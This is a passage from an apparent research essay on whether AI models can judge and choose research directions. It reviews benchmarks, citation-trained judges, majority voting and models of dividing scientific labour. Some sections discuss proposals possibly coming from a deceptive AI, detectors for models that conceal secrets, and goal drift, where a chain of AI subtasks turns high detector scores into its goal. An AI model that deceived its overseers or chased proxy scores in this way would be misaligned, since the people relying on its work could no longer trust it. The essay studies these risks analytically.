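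These scores are higher than those on *TASTE*, but the task may require less judgement. A rule that always picked the direction whose text was more similar to the description of the paper would score 80%, better than any of the models. The rule would work because the alternatives come from other papers, and it involves no judgement of which direction is better. The models weren't simply following this rule, since 77% of their consistent choices of the alternative went against it. But a high score could still come from noticing which direction belongs to the paper.

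The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. At least four models consistently chose the alternative in 24 of the 80 pairs, compared with about 11 expected if the models had disagreed independently at the same overall rate. When the authors wanted to change their method or apply it in practice, the models often preferred to test whether the existing method worked at larger scale or in new settings, which is a sensible follow-up to almost any paper. However, the study didn't count how often each kind of alternative was offered, so this preference may partly reflect the available options.

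The researchers also asked the models to predict which direction the paper's authors would choose, in 157 cases where a model had consistently chosen the alternative. The models kept the alternative in 73% of these cases, became inconsistent in 20%, and switched to the authors' direction in only 7%.

One of the switches involved a paper about a team of AI agents for scientific work. The paper reported that the team's simulation agent often received the wrong tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to make the agents more reliable on long tasks when asked what the project should do next. When asked what the authors would do, it chose to improve the software that coordinates the agents, because this addressed the weakness they had reported.

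Such switches were rare, so the models mostly seem to predict that researchers share their preferences. *TASTE* also compared asking models for their own judgement with asking them to predict a particular researcher's, and found no consistent difference. Fable 5 scored 60% either way, while Opus 5 scored 62% with its own judgement and 51% when predicting the researcher's. Asking an assistant for a prediction evidently isn't enough to make it good at predicting people.

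The authors' direction isn't necessarily the best one. Some future work sections list what the authors would like somebody else to do. In a small pilot, ten people with a median of three years' experience in machine learning made 95 choices and picked the authors' direction in 61% of them. On one pair, all five people who answered preferred the alternative. Since people disagree with the authors this often, the models' disagreements with the authors can't all count as mistakes.

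### Comparing next steps during a project

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares models with researchers on smaller decisions. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

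Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, won 64%. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because every moment was one where the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20%. If Mythos Preview's 64% and this 20% held generally, it would make the better choice overall only if more than about two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours.

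The low score on the strong moments also suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude. The improvement between models is encouraging because they all faced the same 129 moments. But these were tactical decisions, and it was usually clear soon afterwards in the session whether they had worked, so progress on them may not carry over to choosing a research agenda.

### What a given accuracy is worth

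A laboratory can use a judge that is right 60% of the time to compare many proposals. The judge's usefulness depends on how far above average the proposal it ranks highest is likely to be.

Suppose that a judge's scores and the proposals' true quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and have a simple linear relationship, with correlation ρ. For two proposals picked at random, the difference in score and the difference in quality then have the same correlation. The judge is right when both differences have the same sign, which has probability

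1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The highest of ten random values from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the laboratory chooses the highest-scored of ten proposals, that proposal's expected quality is therefore about 1.54ρ standard deviations above the mean.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Expected quality of the top-scored of ten, in standard deviations above average |
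|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 |

More proposals can't easily make up for a weak judge. With 100 proposals, a judge with 60% accuracy gains about 0.78 standard deviations, well short of what a judge with 77% accuracy gains with ten. The weaker judge would need several thousand proposals to match that.

The *TASTE* scores can't go straight into this formula, because it requires random pairs and Baig and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that a researcher found easy to separate. Suppose a benchmark keeps only the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in quality. A judge with a correlation of just 0.15 would get about 60% of those right. The proposal it ranked first out of ten ordinary ones would be only 0.23 standard deviations above average, about half the gain in the table.

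The benchmark also measures agreement with a researcher, not true quality. If two researchers make independent mistakes, each agrees with the truth more often than with the other, so 77% would understate how accurate their judgement is. It would overstate their accuracy if they share mistaken assumptions. We can't tell from the ratings alone which is the case.

### When experts disagree

Agreement between experts is often low. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people choosing the better of two research proposals had an agreement score of 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts in *IdeaScientist* (2026) agreed more, and their scores for 50 proposals had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, they would put about 69% of random pairs in the same order. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average.

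The proposals in *IdeaScientist* came from nine different systems, so they may have varied more in quality than those in *TASTE*, which all came from one carefully filtered process. In *TIGER*, where many of the ideas were poor, a model trained on one researcher's ratings also predicted another's preferences quite well. Experts probably agree much more about which proposals are bad than about which good proposal is best. If so, predicted preferences are better for making a shortlist than for choosing the best proposal on it.

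A small trial by Baig and colleagues shows how uncertain that last step is. In December 2025, they generated 40 proposals with an AI system, chose the two they liked best and entered them in a real selection round at Anthropic without telling the selectors. The two proposals placed 37th and last out of 74.

Even perfect predictions of one researcher's preferences would match a colleague's preferences only as often as the two researchers agree. The reasons for disagreement therefore matter more than small gains in accuracy. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements. In about a third, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both researchers had found the proposal confusing. A model could help with these by clarifying the text and finding the relevant papers.

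Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. One researcher at the laboratory might expect detectors trained on planted secrets to work on natural ones, while another doubts it. Predicting which view is more common wouldn't settle this, but a two-week experiment might. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. The laboratory has to choose these weights itself, because it can only use predictions to learn what other people want.

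Filtering for agreement also makes *TASTE* less useful for judging directions that the field has overlooked, because experts are likely to disagree about those directions and *TASTE* leaves out most of the comparisons on which researchers were unsure. A model could get every pair right and still be no help with such a proposal. The operators could use the predictor to estimate how several different researchers would react to each proposal, drop the proposals that nearly all of them would reject, and look more closely at those they would disagree about.

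## Ranking directions by predicting how the work would turn out

Researchers' opinions of a proposal are useful only if they help predict how the project would go. The laboratory could instead have the predictor forecast the outcome directly, such as whether an experiment would succeed, how many citations the paper would get, or how important the field would consider it ten years later. Developers can also train a model on huge numbers of past outcomes, but the outcomes that are easy to collect aren't quite the ones the laboratory cares about.

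### Ideas before and after the work

Opinions about an idea before anyone has tried it can be badly wrong, especially when AI wrote the idea. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI agent above ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing who had written the ideas.

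| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be chance. Scores before the work were mostly poor predictors of scores after it, and AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated slightly less exciting afterward. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may propose better ideas. Even so, a judge that perfectly predicted the experts' initial scores would have ranked the AI ideas above the human ones.

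### Predicting which method works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model can forecast results directly. They collected pairs of methods that a single paper had compared, such as two ways to bypass a model's safety training, and described each method without its results. The model had to predict which method did better on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

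With a tool for finding earlier papers, the fine-tuned model got 77% right, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right method in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, while a consistent but uninformed preference would score 50%.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4% and a vote among five experts scored 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, each compared with a standard method. The system got 21 right, and guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

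The model may have learned shortcuts, such as favouring the more complicated method. To check, Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that distinguished the methods the system preferred from those it rejected, and kept 289. The system's average accuracy was 81.3% when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so shortcuts may explain some of its success but probably not most of it.

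A much smaller model can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards in language processing. The model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Outside language processing, such as in speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, no version of the model reached 50%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. This is a problem for choosing new directions, because a neglected area has few past results to learn from.

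The version that transferred best, both to these areas and to Wen and colleagues' test, also learned to produce very poor reasons, such as that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates.

### Predicting the size of an effect

A laboratory with ten ideas also wants to know how much each would help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, then ran the changed programs. Five models predicted each new score from the idea and the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best across the 269 ideas. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions correlated at 0.7 with the real changes. By the bell-curve formula used for expert preferences, that correlation is equivalent to ordering about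 75% of random pairs of ideas correctly.

The test was probably easier than choosing among real proposals, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, whereas somebody expects each real proposal to help. Accuracy also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation in outcomes when the task was to classify toxic comments, but only 39% when it was to identify dog breeds. A model may also be able to predict well without judging the idea. In the tests of *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict what machine learning programs will do, statistics about the task alone were enough to predict many of the scores.

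Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When they plotted predicted changes against actual ones, Opus 5.5's line had a slope of 0.61, where 1 would mean that the sizes matched. But any forecaster with incomplete information should predict smaller changes than the ones that occur. If ŷ is the best possible forecast of y from the available information, then Cov(ŷ, y) = Var(ŷ), and the slope is

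Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R²,

where R² is the share of the variation that the forecast explains. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49. Its slope was higher than that, so its predictions were slightly too bold, not too timid. When it predicted a gain of 1, the real gain averaged about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8. The same is true of the other four models, and operators could correct for it by shrinking the forecasts.

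Forecasts can also save money on experiments already under way. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose which of several training runs to continue after a fifth of the budget had been spent. On pre-training runs, its choices ended very close to the best result and used 33.5% to 42.6% less of the budget than continuing the current leaders. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, its forecasts did no better than continuing the leaders.

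### Training a judge on citations

Nearly every paper has a citation count, including papers on the many research directions that have no benchmark. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) used 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 to build 720,341 pairs. The two papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and one had more citations than the other, by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A model used the titles, abstracts and dates to predict which paper had more citations.

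The model wrote eight answers for each pair, with reasoning. A correct answer earned a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and the training algorithm compared each answer with the other seven:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and the rest less likely. If only two of the eight answers were right, each right answer had an A of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of its largest Qwen3 version. A pair counted as correct only if the model was right in both orders.

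| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back papers | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

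GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the held-back papers, so strong models can already do most of what the training teaches. The two papers in each test pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, which makes the pairs easier to judge than most choices on a shortlist.

The judge might simply have recognised well-known research groups or popular topics. Tong and colleagues therefore built 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, subfield and calendar quarter, and 245 pairs on very similar topics. On these pairs, training still raised the accuracy of both Qwen3 versions by 8 to 12 percentage points.

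Memory is another possible explanation, since *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found that models remember highly cited papers slightly better, with a correlation of 0.15. But the largest Qwen3 version also improved from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers published after its base model was released. These controls are fairly convincing evidence that the judge learned something about the content of papers, but they can't show that the content that attracts citations makes research important.

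### Using the judge as a reward

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up research. Scientific Thinker read a paper and wrote several proposals, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared every proposal with every other, and each proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

After the larger Scientific Thinker was trained on 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025, its proposals beat the original model's in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% for papers from later in the year. It also won about 60% of comparisons against GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but 43% against Gemini 3 Pro.

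Three language models decided these contests by predicting which proposal would get more citations, and nobody carried out the proposals. The test therefore shows that Scientific Thinker learned to write abstracts that models expect to get more citations. When an untrained model replaced Scientific Judge in providing the rewards, the win rates were still 73.0% and 70.5%, so well over half of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations.

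The judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, which usually report that the method worked. Scientific Thinker can write an equally confident abstract for a project that would fail. Given the study by Si and colleagues, an AI idea that looks good on paper needs more testing than the judge's assessment.

### What happens when the results are hidden

*TastyBench* tried to remove this advantage by hiding the results. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to a paper's citations over its first 15 months. All the papers were about using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, mathematics or coding in language models. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, and a second model ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs.

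Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at ranking the projects, whether they were asked which project to pursue or which would gain citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking only after reading the full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results.

Scientific Judge may do better because the abstracts it receives include results and the papers it compares are further apart. If so, it would be much less useful to a laboratory choosing among ten similar proposals with no results. *TastyBench* is too small to settle this, and it has no human scores for comparison. Both tests used only published papers, so neither shows that a model can identify a project that will fail.

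### Citations as a substitute for importance

A paper can collect citations because it is important, or because it provides a convenient tool or appeared early in a fashionable area. Citation counts take a year or more to become useful, and by then the fashion may have passed. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how many more citations one paper received than the other. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) notes that citations are heavy-tailed, with a few papers receiving far more than the rest. A judge that ranks one of these papers below an ordinary one loses no more accuracy than if it had misordered two ordinary papers.

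The results in the table suggest that a model trained on citations also learns the field's consensus. Scientific Judge was trained only on citations, yet it predicted reviewers' scores even better than it predicted citations. Reviewers and citing authors evidently value many of the same qualities. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between human review scores and citations for 126 conference submissions. But it also cites an analysis of 8,586 accepted papers in which review scores did not correlate with a measure of disruption, which is how far a paper turns its field away from earlier work. A judge trained on citations may therefore favour good conventional research and be no help in finding a direction the field has overlooked.

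AI could make this worse. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes earlier research which found that references recommended by language models skew towards already influential papers even more than human references do. If researchers accept these recommendations, the next judge will learn partly from what older models recommended.

Better labels might help. *Crystal* (2026) has a model grade each citation's impact relative to the citing paper's other references, so that a passing mention counts for less than a citation of a method the new work depends on. Developers could also train on disruption, though this would reward work for being different as well as being right.

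Predicting a label more accurately helps little if the label is a poor measure of importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that citations have a correlation of 0.4 with importance, and that the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with citations and are related to importance only through citations. The scores' correlation with importance is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the judge would put about 60% of random pairs in the right order of importance. Predicting citations perfectly would raise this to only 63%.

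It would be better to predict how important people will judge the research to be years later, but the predictor has few such judgments to learn from, and they concern research that is decades old. The operators could have the predictor write a review article dated ten years from now, but an article with such a late date is more likely to have an AI author.

### Turning a forecast into a choice

Experimental forecasts have the opposite weakness, in that they can be accurate about something that doesn't matter. A model may correctly predict that a new detector will find 93% of planted secrets, but this is no reason to build the detector if nobody knows whether planted secrets resemble natural ones.

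Forecasts are more useful when the laboratory combines them with its plans. Suppose it intends to spend ten months building on its current detectors, and this work will be wasted if they miss natural secrets. A one-month test would reveal the problem in advance. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of failure, the test avoids three months of wasted work on average, so it is worth running. If the chance is 2%, the test avoids only about six days, which doesn't justify the month it takes. People still have to decide what counts as waste, because the predictor supplies only the probability. One reason not to rank projects by their chance of success is that the laboratory may learn nothing from an experiment that is certain to work.

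### Whether the judge is still human-level

Training on outcomes teaches the model to predict the actual results, even when every expert would disagree. The operators could keep to human-level requests by asking the model to predict experts' forecasts instead, but the experts did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' 45 pairs.

Beating experts who think for nine minutes is well short of exceeding the max human level, because a capable group with five years could study thousands of past experiments and might find the same patterns. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a more demanding comparison. Models and experts designed experiments for the same eight machine learning problems, and the same AI agent wrote the code for both. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This suggests that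 models may pass human experts at tactical choices first. It isn't evidence of superhuman judgement about which problems matter, because the problems were fixed and gave quick feedback.

Superhuman accuracy isn't dangerous in itself. Weather models forecast better than people do without raising concerns about manipulation. The danger was that an AI author could manipulate its readers, and a one-letter answer gives it little room to do that.

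How the laboratory uses the judge matters more. If the judge picks one of ten human-level proposals, each with a 0.1% chance of coming from a deceptive AI, the chosen proposal has at most a 1% chance of coming from one, however the judge chooses. No such limit applies when developers train a model to maximise the judge's score, as they did with Scientific Thinker. Training then pushes the proposals towards whatever the judge rates highest, even if a person would not have written them.

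Operators also can no longer check the judge's reasons. Wen and colleagues' best model gave no reasons, and its accuracy fell to 48% when they trained it on its own written reasoning. The laboratory would have to rely on the judge's record of correct forecasts, which builds up quickly for experiments that take a week but would take decades for research agendas.

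## Combining many judgements and dividing effort among directions

None of the judges so far, human or model, is reliable enough to choose an agenda alone. But a judgement takes only one request, so the operators could have the predictor imitate 101 ordinary researchers, ask each one which of two directions is better, and follow the majority. The vote could make up for the lack of an exceptional judge, as long as the 101 researchers don't all make the same mistakes.

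### Majority votes

If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that a majority of n judges is right, for odd n, is

Σ C(n, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of n. For three judges this is about 65%, and for 101 it is about 98%.

Mathematicians call the general result Condorcet's jury theorem. It also implies that if each judge is right less than half the time, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. Claude Fable 5, for example, got 31% of the same-question pairs in *TASTE* right. If that reflects a real bias and not the small sample, a majority vote of 101 independent judges with that accuracy would almost always pick the proposal the researcher liked less.

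Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' mistakes, n judges are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, 101 judges are worth about 3.3, so their majority is right only about 65% of the time. More judges wouldn't help, since the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. It would be better to find judges who think differently. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent ones, which gives 68%.

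The 65% figure comes from an effective-sample approximation, which matches how much the share of votes varies. But the chance that the majority is right also depends on how the judges' mistakes coincide. Suppose all the judges copy a single opinion on 30% of questions and vote independently on the rest. The correlation is still 0.3, but the majority is right about 87% of the time. The 65% figure fits better if nearly all the judges are wrong on some questions and almost none are wrong on others, which seems more likely for judges who learned from the same text.

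If a predictor gives the worse direction a 70% chance of being better, asking it 101 times will just repeat the mistake. Fable 5 gave nearly the same probabilities when it answered a request twice, so 100 more votes from it would add very little. Using different models also has limited benefit, because they make similar proposals and, in Lossfunk's comparisons, often rejected the authors' direction on the same pairs.

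Operators can estimate the correlation by having the judges predict past experiments with known results. They could try to lower it by giving each judge different evidence, such as the failed experiments or the laboratory's plans, though each judge would then know less.

Even when judges are independent, combining their votes shows only what a typical judge believes. If one researcher in ten sees the value of a neglected direction, adding more voters makes its rejection more likely. Voting can therefore replace exceptional taste for discarding bad proposals, but not for finding good ones that most people would miss. A laboratory that can fund several directions can also support one that only a minority likes.

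### Dividing the teams

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explained why a community may do better if some members work on the option everyone agrees is worse. In his fable, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or, less promisingly, guess and build toy models. Every chemist sensibly chooses crystallography, but only the models would have worked, so they never find the structure.

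Let p₁ and p₂ be the two methods' chances of success with unlimited effort. In one version of Kitcher's model, n workers give method i a success probability of

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where k measures how quickly the methods respond to effort. Each extra worker adds less than the one before. If at most one method can succeed and there are N workers, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

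For example, to detect concealment, the laboratory might divide 12 teams between cross-examining the model (p₁ = 0.6) and studying its internal activity (p₂ = 0.3). With k = 0.2, the formula assigns 7.7 teams to cross-examination.

| Teams on cross-examination | Teams on internal activity | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 55% |
| 8 | 4 | 64% |
| 6 | 6 | 63% |
| 4 | 8 | 57% |
| 0 | 12 | 27% |

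Splitting the teams evenly between the two methods does almost as well as the best split, and it requires no judgement about which method is better. A laboratory that ranks the methods wrongly, and so puts 4 teams on the better method and 8 on the worse one, still does slightly better than a laboratory that puts all 12 on the better method.

This works only because both methods are worth trying. If the laboratory added ten hopeless methods and gave each of the 12 methods one team, its chance of success would fall to 16%. The laboratory still needs enough judgement to make a good shortlist, but the final choice from that shortlist matters much less than it first appears.

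Splitting also requires enough teams. With only three, the laboratory should put them all on cross-examination. Splitting is more attractive for a chain, because it can easily run many teams and because copies of one predictor probably add little to each other's work on the same project. But some projects achieve almost nothing below a critical mass. In Kitcher's model of this case, if there are no more workers than one method needs to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the better method. If there are more workers than that, but too few for both methods, splitting may still be best when the two are about equally promising.

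Human scientists may spread out because they compete. If the teams using each method shared its chance of winning a prize equally, some teams would move to the less crowded method. In the example, they would settle with ten teams on one method and two on the other, giving a 62% chance of success. Copies of a predictor don't have this incentive, so if the operators ask each copy which method is more promising, all 12 will probably choose cross-examination. The operators therefore have to divide the teams themselves.

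To do this, they need rough estimates of each method's prospects, and Kitcher admits that exact probabilities are an idealisation. His historical examples suggest that a direction can be worth funding even when its estimated prospects are low. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have shown that continents couldn't move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off than if everyone had given up on the idea.

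Directions, like judges, can also fail for a shared reason. If five projects each have an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. But suppose all five train detectors on planted secrets, and there is a 30% chance that planted secrets are too unlike natural ones for any detector to work. If each project's overall chance is still 40%, the chance of at least one success falls to 69%. The laboratory should therefore choose projects that rely on different assumptions, even if those projects look less varied.

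### Letting researchers coordinate themselves

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, was much more sceptical of central planning. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few will fit together. Giving everyone a full set of duplicates is only slightly better. The helpers work best when they can all see the same puzzle, because each piece one helper adds shows the others what can come next.

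Scientists divide their effort among directions by reading one another's results and choosing their own next problems. Polanyi thought that if they were isolated from one another, they would soon exhaust the problems they could already see, and progress would stop. He expected almost the same result if one person directed everyone, because the group could then achieve only what that person could.

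Parallel runs of a predictor draw on the same published literature, but none has access to what the others have just found. Working in rounds gives them the findings that people have confirmed so far.

Polanyi objected to central direction because each scientist knew things that nobody at the centre did. This objection is weaker for copies of one predictor, which start with the same knowledge. A run may still encounter details in its own project that never reach the operators. The operators could therefore decide how many teams each direction gets and leave the choice of next experiment to the people or runs closest to the work.

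Polanyi also described a way of combining judgements other than voting. No scientist understands all of science, but each can judge their own specialty and its neighbours, and these overlapping judgements link distant fields. The operators could copy this by having an imitated statistician judge only the statistical part of a proposal. But if the same predictor imitates all the specialists, it may make the same mistake in every part.

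A group may do better when its members don't all see everything. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data science competitions in which groups with less efficient communication networks consistently found better solutions. But *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* uses simulations to argue that reduced communication helps only under limited conditions, and that there are ways to improve difficult inquiries with fewer drawbacks. Keeping a chain's runs separate for safety may therefore add some variety, but its designers shouldn't count on this benefit.

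### Simulated researchers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 possible approaches to one topic. Each approach's height represents its significance, and most of the grid is flat, with two hills. "Controls" ignore other scientists and climb when they find a slope. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches.

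Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after an average of 80 steps. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but needed an average of 6,075 steps when they succeeded. Ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant approaches the group explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found coding errors in two of the three rules. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time. The followers treated an equally good approach as an improvement, so many of them moved back and forth between the same two squares forever. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed it, found both peaks in an average of 249 steps.

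Mavericks no longer helped followers once the followers' code was corrected. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the significant approaches without mavericks and 21% with 50 mavericks. The mavericks were still good explorers, but Alexander and colleagues showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy.

Despite the criticism, dividing scientists into explorers and followers still helps in later models, under certain conditions. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the original result to implausible modelling choices and built a landscape in which the division helps, with one restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity and learning from others help only when the problems are difficult enough.

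Some exploration therefore seems worthwhile, but the simulations don't show how much of it a laboratory should fund. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, research costs nothing and a scientist who tries an approach immediately learns exactly how significant it is, so trying many directions looks much easier than it is.

### How cautiously scientists choose

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) treats biomedical knowledge as a network in which each point is a molecule and a link joins two molecules that appear in the same article or patent. The researchers used millions of articles published over 30 years to estimate how scientists choose which links to explore, then compared this with thousands of simulated strategies. They measured a strategy's efficiency by how many experiments it needed to uncover the network.

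Rzhetsky and colleagues found that scientists mostly study the surroundings of molecules that are already central, and that this slows discovery, especially in mature fields. Research also becomes more conservative as a field ages, whereas efficient strategies begin near familiar molecules, where many links are still undiscovered, and move towards riskier, more distant combinations as the easy links run out. Publishing more failed experiments would also speed up discovery.

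A companion study, described in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), found that scientists were six times as likely to repeat known links as to create new ones. Drug development looks similar in *The clinical trials puzzle*, which models how developers choose which proteins to target. Developers keep returning to proteins that others have already tested. They add only 21 new targets in an average year, and a single protein accounts for 17% of all drugs.

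These findings suggest that an accurate predictor would imitate scientists' caution, which arises partly because journals and employers reward steady results. The predictor would do this even though it has no career to protect. The operators could correct for this by reserving some teams for distant combinations and increasing their share as the agenda matures. But uncovering a network quickly isn't the same as making important discoveries, so the findings don't prove that every mature field should take more risks.

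### When cheap trials can replace taste

If the chain chooses experiments poorly, its progress could stall even if it does every experiment well. According to *AI 2027*, AI research would hit sharply diminishing returns without better experiment selection, because hardware is limited and results take time. If a project needs four weeks of design and coding and then two weeks of computing, speeding up the design and coding can make it at most three times as fast. Further gains would require more hardware, shorter experiments or better choices of experiments. Doubling the share of experiments worth running would be worth about as much as doubling the hardware.

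In simulations in *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, even simple heuristics for choosing experiments saved considerable work compared with choosing at random. *TasteVal* found that models already seem good at this kind of tactical choice, so the greater danger is that they will efficiently run experiments for a project that was not worth starting.

A chain that often chooses poor research directions can compensate by trying more of them. A chain whose choices are good 2% of the time needs about five times as many trials to find a good direction as a selector whose choices are good 10% of the time. If the chain can run more than five times as many trials with the same resources, it will find more good directions on average.

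This assumes that the laboratory can recognise a good direction when it tries one. Suppose a short trial passes 90% of good directions and 5% of bad ones. With the strong selector, the laboratory runs 200 trials to include 20 good directions, and 18 good and 9 bad ones pass. With the weak selector, it runs 1,000 trials to include 20 good directions, and 18 good and 49 bad ones pass. If every direction that passes then takes six months of a team's time, the short trials create a great deal of further work. If the trial passed only one bad direction in 1,000, about one bad direction would pass with the weak selector.

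| | Clear result | Unclear result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap trial | Try many directions. Taste matters little. Example: scoring a new detector on planted secrets | Promising results pile up, and judging them becomes the bottleneck. Example: proposing new definitions of concealment |
| Expensive trial | Selection matters, but each result improves later forecasts. Example: training a large model to see whether it learns to evade detectors | Taste matters most, and mistakes may go unnoticed for years. Example: a long study of how models come to keep secrets |

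Cheap trials also lose their advantage as the easy discoveries run out. If each success doubled the number of trials needed for the next, a tenfold fall in the cost of a trial would be cancelled out after three or four successes. Each trial the predictor designs also adds another chance of a manipulative output. Stopping weak projects early would save some of the cost, if early results help predict which projects will succeed.

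Quick trials with clear results also tend to attract more than their share of effort, because they produce visible successes. The laboratory can test a new detector on planted secrets in an afternoon, but it usually doesn't know the right answer for natural secrets. A chain that directs effort towards past successes will therefore keep improving scores on planted secrets, even if natural ones matter more. The laboratory could counter this by spending some of its budget on making unclear results clearer. For instance, it could train a model on ordinary data, keep a full record of that data, and then search the record for secrets the model picked up without anyone planting them. This would be slow and expensive, but every later detector could then be tested quickly on natural secrets.

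## Keeping a long chain of subtasks on its goal

The laboratory wanted to know when a model conceals something, but a chain that keeps raising its scores on planted secrets has, in effect, made high scores its goal. This gradual change of goal over many steps is called goal drift.

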